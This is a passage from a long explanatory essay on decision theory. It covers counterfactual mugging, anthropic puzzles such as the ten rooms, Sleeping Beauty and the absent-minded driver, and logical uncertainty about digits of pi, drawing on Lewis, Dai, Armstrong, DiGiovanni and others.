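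However, Omega turns $100 into $10,000, whereas a gift of $100 gives the poor person only $100. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, agreeing in advance to make the gift is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0. The agreement is worth making only if a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If it is worth five times as much, the agreement is worth ½ × 500 − ½ × 100 = 200 on the rich person's scale.

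Rawls's own rule implies that you should refuse Omega. He thought that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible rather than maximise the average. If you would refuse, you get nothing however the coin lands, but if you would pay, you could lose $100. The case for paying depends on people behind the veil maximising the average, as the economist John Harsanyi believed they would.

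The comparison with charity works best for the quantum coin, where your double exists and is $10,000 better or worse off depending on your choice. A veil of ignorance is a way to be fair to people whose interests conflict, and it gives you a reason to consider your double's position as well as your own. If there is only one world, nobody in it misses out because you refuse, so it is hard to see whom you would be treating unfairly.

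### A double inside Omega

Omega could also make the heads world real by simulating it. Suppose the coin landed tails and Omega is simulating what would have happened on heads. Omega gives your simulated double a simulated $10,000 if it predicts that you will pay. Assume you are sure you are the real one.

If your double is conscious and can spend the money, she gains from your being a payer, just as she would in another branch. But one of Nesov's commenters notes that you can't evaluate a simulation without knowing how long Omega will keep it running. If Omega switches it off after your double has spent only $50, her prize was worth at most $50 to her. Paying $100 would then be a loss even if you cared about her as much as yourself.

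There may also be nobody in the simulation. Another commenter worries that Omega creates and kills a copy of him whenever it makes a prediction, and says he would mainly want Omega to stop. The reply is that Omega might be able to predict your decision without running anything morally significant, perhaps just by checking which decision theory you follow. In that case the prediction would be correct, but nobody would benefit from it.

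People also disagree about how much a short-lived copy matters. One commenter imagines being a program on a memory stick. Every day Omega makes 10,000 copies of him, and an hour later it destroys all but one of the 10,001 programs and gives the survivor a faster computer. He says he wouldn't mind, and would regard each destroyed copy as an hour of lost memory. Another commenter finds this terrifying, because he would almost certainly wake up as a copy that would soon be destroyed. Someone who shares the first view may see little point in giving $10,000 to a double who is about to vanish. Someone who shares the second may think the double has a life of her own, and that the money matters for as long as she lives.

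If you evaluate policies and care only about money in the real world, you pay whether Omega simulates the heads world in detail or just looks up the answer. This is because you assigned a prior probability of one half to a world in which the real coin landed heads and you collected real money.

### Lewis's worlds

David Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, held that talk of possible worlds is literally true. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) explains that on this view, called *modal realism*, our whole cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds, with no causal connections and no distances in space or time between them. Every way things could have gone is how they do go in some world. No one in another world is you, but some people there, your *counterparts*, are very like you. So if Omega's coin landed tails here, it landed heads for one of your counterparts, and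 she may now have $10,000.

If every possible world is real, the worlds where the coin lands heads don't give you the same reason to pay as a quantum branch does. They already include worlds where Omega has predicted that your counterpart would pay and others where it has predicted that she would refuse, and your choice neither adds winners nor removes them. Even someone who cares equally about all her counterparts can't improve their total winnings by paying. In quantum mechanics, which branches exist depends on the initial conditions and the physical laws, so not everything you can imagine happens in a branch of significant weight.

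A follower of FDT can object that not every combination is possible. If your decision procedure outputs "pay" when Omega asks for $100, it does so in every world where it exists, just as a sum has the same answer in every world. The counterparts who share your procedure therefore all win on heads if you pay and all miss out if you refuse. This restores a link between your choice and their winnings, but only if you can suppose that your procedure outputs something other than what it actually does. Barnett rejects that supposition as contradictory.

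The fixed total raises a more general problem. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) discusses an argument, which Lewis attributes to Robert Adams, that your failure to do some good doesn't matter because a counterpart of yours does it. Suppose you can give $100 to someone who badly needs it. If you give it, a counterpart elsewhere keeps hers, and if you keep it, a counterpart gives. The plurality of worlds contains the same amount of generosity either way. The conclusion is that modal realism is somehow immoral, because it gives you no reason to do anything good.

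Lewis answered this charge in a section called "A Road to Indifference?". He said that we aren't trying to improve the sum of all worlds, so it doesn't matter that we can't. We care about what we do ourselves and about the people around us. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his remark that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough". He thought such an ethics was probably too universalistic already, and a betrayal of our particular affections. In his view, anyone who thinks of morality in terms of virtue, honour and loyalty, or of rules, rights and duties, should regard evils in other worlds as irrelevant.

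This is a good answer to the charge of indifference. You don't want to be the person who keeps the $100, and a counterpart's generosity can't satisfy that wish. But the answer also removes the reason to pay Omega for a counterpart's sake. Someone who accepts it believes that the winner on heads is as real as a next-door neighbour, yet gives that winner no more weight than a fictional character. So even if the other world is real, you still need a reason to care what happens in it.

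Quantum branches are harder for her to dismiss. After a measurement, she might say that an ethics that covers only her own branch is universalistic enough, but before it, every future branch contains one of her successors, and she has to care about some of them to have any basis for choosing. If she stops caring about a branch once she learns she isn't in it, she has to explain why that discovery matters so much.

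Cresswell defends modal realism in a different way. He argues that a possible-worlds account of morality can make a statement about what you ought to do true or false before anyone has considered what worlds are. The problem, if there is one, would therefore be just as bad for someone who thinks possible worlds are abstract. If the same is true of Omega's offer, your answer shouldn't depend on whether you believe in Lewis's worlds. This suits people who evaluate policies, since their formula requires only a probability for each world, but it suits people who refuse on principle equally well, because they too can ignore what worlds are.

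### Probabilities as degrees of care

One of Nesov's commenters, who believes that every possible world exists, thinks it is trivial that you should pay, because the version of him who saw heads exists just as much as he does. He thinks the difficult question is whether the worlds have weights and, if so, where the weights come from.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, considers four answers in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009):

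- Only one world is real, and its probability is how strongly you believe that it is the real one.
- All worlds are real, and a world's probability is how strongly you believe that you are in it.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probability measures how real each one is.
- All worlds are equally real, and a world's probability is how much you care about it.

Dai's main worry about all four answers is that the probabilities seem arbitrary. Before you have observed anything, your prior ought to express complete ignorance, but you can't write one down without putting some information into it. For example, you could treat the world as the output of a computer running a random program, which makes simple worlds more probable than complicated ones. But you would have to choose a kind of computer, and you would have no basis for the choice. Dai leans towards the fourth answer because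 arbitrariness is least troubling there, since people are allowed to care about things without evidence, whereas believing something without evidence seems like a mistake.

In ordinary bets, you can't tell a degree of care from a degree of belief. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth $50 to you whether you half believe in the heads world or give it half of your care. The two readings give different results once you have seen tails. If the half was a belief about which world is real, seeing tails reduces it to zero. If it was a measure of care, you have learned which world you are in, but the person who saw heads is as real as before, and you have no automatic reason to care about her less. Paying is therefore still worth $4,950 to you.

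One of his commenters thinks this gives people far too much freedom. If there is no fact about which world is real, he sees no reason not to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out the way he wants. The difference between a creationist and an atheist would also become a matter of taste. The replies are that he presumably cares about what happens to him in other worlds, and that wishing doesn't change what he cares about. For example, he probably wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets if someone convinced him that all possible worlds are real. The commenter calls this a good point, but he still thinks that his memories, in which wishing for things has never worked, are evidence about which world he will go on experiencing.

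*What Does Probability Really Mean* (2022) reports that many people who discuss these puzzles online still seem to prefer degrees of care to degrees of reality, although its author has reservations. *Probabilities Are Not the Right Concept*, which builds on Dai's work among others, starts by observing that a 10% probability of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. Quantum randomness may make the weather slightly uncertain, but most of the 10% comes from what the forecaster doesn't know.

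If the prior measures how much someone cares about each world, paying Omega is easy to justify, but only for people who still care about the other world once they know which one they are in. Suppose someone cares only about the world she is in, whichever that turns out to be. Before the toss, she doesn't know which world that is, so she hopes she is someone who would pay. Once the coin lands tails, she knows, and she keeps her $100. Her values haven't changed, and if Dai is right that people are allowed to have arbitrary values, she has made no mistake. Lewis thought this kind of egocentric aim perfectly proper, and learning that the other world is real gives her no reason to give it up.

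## Not knowing which decider you are: the ten rooms and the absent-minded driver

When Omega asks you for $100, you know how the coin landed. But judging by act and judging by policy can also lead to different choices when you have good but inconclusive evidence about the coin, nobody predicts anything, and everyone wants the same thing. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh invented an example, which the post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates.

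Ten people want to raise money for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he makes nine of them deciders. If it lands heads, he picks one at random to be the decider. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yes" or "no", and his donation depends on their answers.

| | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) |
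|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $1,000 | $100 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | $0 | cannot happen |

If the ten could agree on a policy beforehand, they would choose "no", which raises $700 for certain. "Yes" raises ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550 on average.

Suppose you are in your room and learn that you are a decider. This had a probability of 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so the probability of tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. "Yes" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 from "no". But every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity will get $550 on average. The post's puzzle is to find the mistake without simply answering that UDT recommends "no".

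### Nine people counting the same donation

The probability is correct, so the mistake is elsewhere. Suppose the ten play 100 times, and one of them, Amy, is a decider in about half of the games.

| | Amy is a decider (50 games) | Amy isn't a decider (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 45 tails, 5 heads | 5 tails, 45 heads |
| Average donation if deciders say yes | $910 | $190 |
| Average donation if deciders say no | $700 | $700 |

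Amy is right that a "yes" policy gets the charity an average of $910 in the games where she is a decider. But as one of the commenters points out, she has left out the games where she isn't one. In those games, the coin has usually landed heads, the deciders reason as she does, and the charity gets an average of $190.

Her evidence would be useful to an outsider who opened one door at random and then chose for the whole group. The outsider should say "yes" on finding a decider, for an average of $910, and otherwise "no", for $700, which averages $805 overall. But if a host who knew the result always showed her a decider, she would learn nothing about the coin from seeing one, and she should say "no". The group is in the same position as the outsider with the host, because somebody will learn that she is a decider however the coin lands. Another commenter says that the deciders, as a collective,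 learn nothing new from being told that they are deciding.

Another way to explain the mistake is that on tails, nine people each take full credit for the same $1,000. If they split the credit equally, "yes" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider and "no" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. "No" is again better, by the same ratio as $700 to $550.

If the organiser made a separate donation for each decider, there would be nothing to divide. A policy of "yes" would raise ½ × 9 × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $4,550 on average, and "no" would raise $3,500. "Yes" would be the better policy, and Amy's calculation would give the right answer. So whether to use the updated probability in this way depends on whether the payoff comes once for each decider or once for the whole group.

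A follower of CDT doesn't count other people's votes as her own, so her best answer depends on what she expects them to say. If she expects the others to say "no", her own "yes" is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, and "no" is worth $700. If she expects them to say "yes", then "yes" is worth $910 and "no" is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70. Either answer is stable once everyone expects it. One commenter compares this with arranging to meet a friend at a pizzeria. On the way you notice a better-looking one two blocks away, but you go to the one you agreed on because you would rather eat together.

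### From ten rooms to Omega

The ten rooms turn into a counterfactual mugging if you change the number of deciders. Compared with "no", "yes" raises $300 more on tails and $600 less on heads. Let s be the share of people who are deciders on tails, and let 1 − s be the share on heads. In Psy-Kosh's problem s is 0.9. The probability of tails, once you know you are a decider, is also s, so the advantage of "yes" is:

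- before the toss: ½ × 300 − ½ × 600 = −150
- as a decider: 300s − 600(1 − s) = 900s − 600

| Deciders on tails | Deciders on heads | Advantage of "yes" before the toss | Advantage of "yes" to a decider who has updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −$150 | −$150 |
| 90% | 10% | −$150 | $210 |
| 99% | 1% | −$150 | $291 |
| 100% | 0% | −$150 | $300 |

In the last row, everybody is a decider on tails and nobody is on heads. The organiser can keep the payoffs the same only by predicting what people would have said on tails and donating $100 or $700 on heads depending on the prediction. If you are a decider, you know that the coin landed tails and that saying "no" costs the charity $300, but the same policy would have earned it $600 more on heads. This is a counterfactual mugging in which paying means saying "no". If the ten people are copies of you who share a bank account, the money belongs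 to one person, as in Nesov's puzzle.

Someone who says "no" in the ten rooms because it is the better policy should also pay Omega, since the value of the policy is the same in every row. It is also consistent to say "yes" whenever s is above two thirds and refuse Omega. It is harder to justify saying "no" when s is 99% and "yes" when it is 100%.

But sharing credit supports that combination. As long as at least one person decides on heads, each decider's share of the advantage of "yes" is $30 from tails minus $60 from heads, whatever s is. When s reaches 100%, nobody is left to share the loss on heads, so only the $30 remains. Until then, you might be the one person on heads whose answer determines the whole donation, which gives you a reason to say "no" that you lose once you are sure of tails. The limiting case therefore shows that the same policy is best in both problems, but someone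 who divides the credit can still answer them differently.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic* reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist, or from your position among other observers. Its best-known puzzle is *Sleeping Beauty*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give tails a probability of 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" think she should give it 2/3 (and heads 1/3), because two of the three possible awakenings happen on tails.

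In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to work out what Beauty should do without deciding what she should believe. Each time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will give the same answer every time, because she can't tell the awakenings apart.

- If she cares about the total amount of money, a policy of buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2. She should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would.
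- If she treats the awakenings as different people and cares about their average, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x. She should buy only below £1/2, as a halfer would.

Selfish agents can also differ in how much they should pay. Suppose a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. If you care only about your own body, you don't mind what happens on heads if someone else is created, so your chance of losing £x on heads is only 1/4, and you should pay up to £2/3. If you would count whoever exists on heads as yourself, you should pay up to £1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder to define than altruism.

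To extend this reasoning to people who aren't exact copies, he defines a *linking* between agents as a restriction on the combinations of choices they can make. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing in it leads the agents to make it true. Identical agents act on the same belief in the same way, so they choose alike even if they believe they will choose differently. A linking on which they choose alike is therefore self-confirming, while one on which they choose differently isn't. An agent who follows *anthropic decision theory* accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same. She maximises expected utility given those linkings, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, such as 1/2 for heads.

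The agents needn't agree about everything. Suppose each of them has a 50% chance of liking the colour of the coupon, and liking it makes the coupon worth another 5p to her. They can still count on choosing alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it, but not at prices in between, where the extra 5p could change an agent's choice.

In the ten rooms, deciders who accept that they will all give the same answer compare $550 for "yes" with $700 for "no", and say "no". If each of them raised a separate donation and they cared about the total, they would compare $4,550 for "yes" with $3,500 for "no", and say "yes". Armstrong's theory handles both cases without specifying how likely a decider should think tails is.

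He calls it the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, and claims only that it is useful to follow, not that it is the ideal theory. His argument starts from the principle that an agent can commit herself to a later choice. He extends this to people who never had the chance to commit by adding that how a problem arose shouldn't matter. He imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and asks whether she would pay to get those memories back before deciding about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't, but this depends on her not having committed to anything on Sunday. Someone who thinks real commitments matter would want to know whether she had made one.

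### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni takes this view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). He defends following EDT while also updating on one's own position, as thirders do, although Rachael Briggs has shown that a bookmaker can offer people who do this a set of bets that they will accept and are sure to lose money on. In one version of her argument, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

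| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | wins $17 | loses $14 |
| Bets on waking | loses $19 | wins $6 twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 to her, so she takes it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to make the same choice on both days. Accepting is therefore worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she accepts again. Together, the bets lose her $2 however the coin landed.

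The Beauty who accepts the bet counts the extra awakening twice, once when she raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and again when she doubles her winnings on tails. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the $6 she can win now, so she values the bet at about −$2.33. A halfer who follows EDT counts both wins but gives tails a probability of only 1/2, so she values it at −$3.50. Both refuse the bet. In the ten rooms, a decider who says "yes" makes the same mistake as the Beauty who accepts, if it is one. She uses the number of deciders to raise the probability of tails to 0.9, then also treats all of their answers as depending on hers.

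DiGiovanni doesn't think it is one. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, he says, she will commit to accepting only the first bet, since both together lose money and she has nothing yet to update on. If she can't, she will wake up with good reason to think tails likely, and she will then expect the second bet to be favourable whether or not she accepted the first. She loses money on a combination of bets that she never had the chance to accept or reject as a whole. He mentions the similar view that you should commit to paying Omega if you can, but needn't pay if you had no chance to commit beforehand.

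He also objects to choosing beliefs for the sake of the decisions they lead to. Followers of EDT and CDT would then have to assign tails different probabilities, and the right probability could also depend on how much Beauty cares about her other awakenings, even though her values have nothing to do with how the coin landed. The earlier Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties shows that a follower of EDT can lose money even if she refuses to update, when her awakenings differ slightly but she still acts the same way in each.

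His argument about beliefs is convincing for the ten rooms, where even people who say "no" can agree that a decider should give tails a probability of 0.9. It doesn't follow that she should multiply $1,000 by 0.9, because beliefs can be correct without being the right weights for every choice. She can use the prior to choose a policy for the whole group and still keep her updated belief about the coin.

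A comment on the post raises a different problem. Suppose you can alter yourself, but you don't want to commit to a particular policy because you expect to be better at working out the best one later. You would then do well to become someone who doesn't update in this way and no longer gives her own position special importance. Most agents would probably end up like this, and the commenter finds it strange that hardly anyone would update if updating is correct. But like the earlier argument that a refuser would rewrite itself before meeting Omega, this argument gives a person a reason to change only before she goes into the room.

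### The absent-minded driver

The deciders in the ten rooms are different people, but Piccione and Rubinstein's *absent-minded driver* is one person who may face the same decision twice. He is planning a drive home along a motorway with two junctions. He gets $0 if he leaves at the first, $4 if he leaves at the second, and $1 if he stays on past both. The junctions look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

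He can't plan to continue at the first junction and leave at the second, because he won't know which is which. But he can use a random device that tells him to continue with probability p. His plan is then worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives him an average of $4/3, or about $1.33. Without a random device, he could get at most $1, by always continuing.

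Suppose he adopts the best plan and comes to a junction. He always reaches the first, and he reaches the second two thirds of the time. On average, three trips include three visits to the first junction and two to the second, so he thinks the probability that he is now at the first is 3/5. He then asks which p would be best from here:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is his expected payoff if he is already at the second junction, where leaving pays $4 and continuing pays $1. The total is highest when p is 1/3, which seems to be worth $1.80, compared with $1.60 for keeping p at 2/3. He therefore wants to change his plan, although he knew all along that he would reach a junction. If he changes it every time, he will average only V(1/3) = $1.

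Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), resolve the conflict by looking at what he can decide. At a junction, he can choose only whether to leave there. He may face the same choice at the other junction, but he can't make it now, so he should hold what he does there fixed. If he expects to follow his plan at the other junction, his options are worth:

- Continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $4) + 2/5 × $1 = $1.60
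- Leave: 3/5 × $0 + 2/5 × $4 = $1.60

He can't gain by departing from his plan, whichever option his random device picks. The calculation that favoured 1/3 was wrong because it let him change both choices at once and also gave extra weight to being at the second junction. This counts the second junction twice, just as Beauty counted her second awakening twice.

The match isn't a coincidence of these payoffs. If he plans to continue with probability q, his probability of being at the first junction is 1/(1 + q), and continuing is better than leaving by

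(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

The numerator of this fraction is the slope of V at q, so he wants to continue more often than he planned exactly when a slightly higher q would have been better. At the best plan the slope is zero, so he has no reason to change it.

Under this solution, continuing and leaving are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan but not much reason to follow it either. The solution also needs the random device. If he could only plan to do the same thing every time, always continuing would be the best plan. But at each junction he would think he was equally likely to be at either one, and would value leaving at ½ × $4 = $2, compared with $1 for continuing. He couldn't settle on always leaving either, because he would then know he was at the first junction and would expect $4 if he continued and left at the next.

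A follower of EDT can't hold the other choice fixed if he thinks his choice at one junction is evidence about his choice at the other. He would have to remove the double counting from his probabilities instead, as a halfer does. So whether a theory of choice recommends the best plan can depend on which theory of belief it is combined with.

### When you may be the simulation

As explained earlier, followers of CDT refuse to pay Omega if they are sure they aren't in a simulation. But suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega predicts your choice by simulating you and telling the simulated you that it landed tails. When Omega asks you for $100, you could then be the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads. If you think these are equally likely, and you care only about the money the real person gets, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. A follower of CDT should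 now pay, because if she is in the simulation, her choice causes Omega to give the real person $10,000.

But she must care about that person, because a simulation who wants money for herself gets nothing by paying. The deciders in the ten rooms didn't have this problem, because they all wanted to help the same charity.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine the limits of this idea, starting with Newcomb's problem. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are the predictor's simulation, taking one box has a 50% chance of putting $1,000,000 in the real box and a 50% chance of costing you $1,000, so its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

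They then consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. A policy of taking one box is worth $750,000, and taking both is worth $251,000. You can think of this predictor as tossing a coin. On tails, he simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, he fills it at random. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one decider on heads and two on tails, you and the simulation. A halfer thinks she has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and a thirder thinks she has a 1/3 chance.

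With $1,000,000 at stake, the thirder and the halfer both take one box, but with a smaller prize their different probabilities can lead them to different choices. If the closed box might contain $2,500, a policy of taking one box is worth $1,875 and a policy of taking both is worth $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that taking one box is worth about $167 more than taking both (1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000), so she chooses the better policy. A halfer who follows CDT calculates that it is worth $125 less (1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000), so she takes both.

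The general rule for thirders, which Cooper and colleagues call *Generalised Thirding*, gives the probability of being at a decision point s as

P(s) = E[number of times you are at s] / E[total number of decisions you make]

where E is the average if you follow your policy. This is how the driver arrived at 3/5. A theorem that Cooper and colleagues trace to Piccione and Rubinstein shows that if every other decider is an exact copy of you, a follower of CDT who uses these probabilities will be content with the policy that is best ex ante. The reason is the one that made the driver content, since no small change to the best policy can improve it.

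Many predictors aren't exact copies of anyone, so Cooper and colleagues describe another agent with a function F, which gives the probabilities of her actions for each policy you might have. The results they can prove depend on how smooth F is.

- If F is a polynomial that you can write without negative coefficients, you can replace the other agent with a fixed number of simulations of you. A follower of CDT who thinks she may be any of them can accept the best policy.
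- If F is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, you can approximate the other agent with more and more simulations. Policies that CDT accepts in these approximations then get as close as you like to a best policy.
- If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, you don't need an explicit simulation. You can weight each place you might be by how strongly the agent there responds to small changes in your policy. CDT then accepts every policy that is best ex ante.

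Accepting a policy isn't the same as recommending it, as their example of the twins Dorothea and Theodora shows. In a version with money, Dorothea gets $2 if she defects, and $3 if Theodora cooperates on two separate awakenings, with no memory of the first on the second. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

You can get the same probabilities by supposing that on each awakening Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated.

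CDT then accepts three policies: never cooperating, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The third is the best, and is worth about $2.19 ex ante. Never cooperating is worth about $2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about $1.68, the least of any policy. A follower of CDT could also settle on either "yes" or "no" in the ten rooms. If she already expects to follow a poor policy, these probabilities may give her no reason to leave it.

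The approach also has limits that better probabilities can't remove. F jumps if, for example, a predictor fills the box only for people who are certain to take just one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such jumps are allowed, there is a problem in which CDT rejects the best policy under every theory of where you might be that meets two modest conditions. The theory must allow that you could be any exact copy of you that might exist, and that your choice affects what that copy does. It must also give zero probability to your being in a situation that can't arise. Their positive results also assume that agents who randomise do so independently each time.

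DiGiovanni's complaint about beliefs that depend on decisions also applies here. If a predictor has only studied your character, it is odd to think that you may be a thought in his mind, and odder to believe it because it makes CDT recommend taking one box. Cooper and colleagues limit which beliefs you can adopt by requiring that the probabilities not depend on what you want. But they judge which policy is best as a follower of EDT would, by what you should expect given that you have it. A follower of CDT who thinks her policy couldn't have influenced the predictor may not accept this standard.

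### Two labelled copies

The driver would do much better if the junctions had numbers. He could then plan to continue at the first and leave at the second, and get $4 for certain. Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* uses a similar case to argue for replacing his original theory with UDT1.1. Omega makes two copies of you, numbers them 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

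Without labels, the copies could do no better than toss coins, which would make them choose differently half the time and earn them $5 each on average. The labels should let them do better, but under the original theory, copy 1 asks only what the program should return on the input "1", and the answer depends on what the program returns on the input "2". If she expects copy 2 to choose A, she chooses B. But copy 2 may expect her to choose A and also choose B, and then neither gets anything. Believing that they will choose alike, as Armstrong's identical agents do, doesn't help them.

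The original theory can succeed if its probabilities already imply that copy 1 wins by choosing A and copy 2 wins by choosing B. Each copy then chooses accordingly, and their choices together make those probabilities correct. However, the theory doesn't explain where the copies would get such convenient beliefs.

UDT1.1 has four policies to compare, since each number can go with either letter. The two that win are "1 chooses A and 2 chooses B" and the reverse. The program needs a rule for breaking the tie, such as taking the one that comes first alphabetically. Both copies run the same program, so they pick the same policy, and each looks up the choice it assigns to her number. Two people who merely think alike might break the tie differently and get nothing.

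The ten rooms have no such tie, but they also show why it matters to choose a whole policy. Suppose the rooms are numbered, so that each person has a different input. If you choose only your own answer and expect everyone else to say "yes", you should say "yes" too, even if you don't update on being a decider. Your answer affects the donation only if you are a decider. The prior probability that you are a decider and the coin lands tails is 9/20, and the prior probability that you are a decider and it lands heads is 1/20. Saying "yes" therefore contributes 9/20 × $1,000 + 1/20 × $100 = $455 to the average donation, while saying "no" contributes 1/20 × $700 = $35. Ten people who reason this way can all say "yes" and raise an average of $550. If they instead compare all 1,024 ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to the rooms, they will find that the best is "no" in every room, which raises $700.

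## A coin replaced by a digit of pi: when the other world is impossible

Omega's coin could have landed heads, so the world in which you would have won $10,000 was possible. Now suppose Omega uses the 10,001st decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit is even, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. Omega tells you the digit is 5 and asks for the money.

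Nesov described this version later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, with odd and even swapped. You can tell a complete and consistent story in which the coin lands heads, but not one in which this digit is even, because a different digit would contradict the definition of pi.

### Not knowing what you could work out

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about something that already follows from what you know. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces the subject by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. You know the definition of pi, which determines the digit, but you haven't computed it. It seems reasonable to think odd and even equally likely, and to pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is even.

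Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi, because anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. A commenter makes this point under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a post by Cousin_it, who also found the symmetric offer. Someone replies that a probability of one half is consistent with what you have worked out so far. Another commenter imagines a safe you can open once you solve a math problem, with an ordinary fact about the world inside. Not knowing the fact then seems much the same as not knowing the solution.

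If you haven't computed the digit, a policy of paying Omega is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as for the coin. However, the sum now includes a world that couldn't exist. You can still use the sum if "possible world" means one you can't yet rule out.

### The same wish to commit

Cousin_it argues for treating the two offers alike by imagining a program too slow to compute the digit. This program has to write a faster one, which will meet Omega and can compute the digit easily. The slow program gets any money the faster one wins.

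1. The first program has to decide only whether the second will pay when Omega asks.
2. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.
3. The first program thinks odd and even equally likely, so it accepts.
4. A program that always does what it would have committed to must therefore pay, even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

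Writing "work out the digit, then decide" would not help the first program do better. Omega asks for money only when the digit is odd, so an instruction for even digits would never apply.

Like the earlier arguments about commitment, this one does not give people a reason to pay if they already know the digit and never committed to anything.

Wei Dai had raised the issue a week earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, where two agents want different things. In a version with money, Omega looks at the millionth digit of pi. If it is odd, you can either take $10,000 or let a stranger have $1,000,000. If it is even, the stranger can either take $10,000 or let you have $1,000,000. Before either of you knows the digit, you would both agree to let the other have the million, since that is worth $500,000 to each of you on average, while always taking the $10,000 is worth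 $5,000. You then compute the digit and find that it is odd. The stranger asks you to honour the deal you would have made.

One commenter is troubled that knowing the digit seems to make the problem worse, whatever the digit is. If you both know it, the person who chooses takes $10,000 and the other gets nothing, so nobody receives the million. But Dai doubts that you should always act on deals you would have made in ignorance. He asks what you would have agreed to if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

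### Whether an impossible world can count

If your only reason to pay Omega is to benefit a double who really exists, you have no reason to pay the $100 this time. Pi has the same digits in every quantum branch, in each of Lewis's worlds, and in any simulation that calculates correctly, so no double of yours has won $10,000 because this digit was even.

The digit is also a problem for Dai's suggestion that a prior measures how much you care about each world. Cousin_it asks whether you should really keep making bargains that help copies of yourself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter thinks the idea is confused, because you can care about what mathematical statements describe but not about the statements themselves. If the prior instead measures what you didn't know, the digit poses no more of a problem than a coin that has already landed under a cup.

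Another difference is that a better reasoner with the same evidence would have known the digit from the start, but could not have predicted a fair coin toss. Your probability of one half for the digit therefore reflects your slowness, and it seems odd to give up $100 because you were once too slow to work out the digit. A commenter on Cousin_it's post adds that nobody would commit to paying if Omega's "coin" were as simple as 1 = 1, because everyone would know the result in advance.

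This doesn't draw a sharp line between coins and sums, since how long a sum takes depends on who is doing it. Dai asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0 and asked for money because 0 is even. If he wouldn't, Dai asked, what was special about a digit of pi? Nesov answered that the same reasoning applies to both, although it is much harder to imagine 0 being odd, because so much else would have to change.

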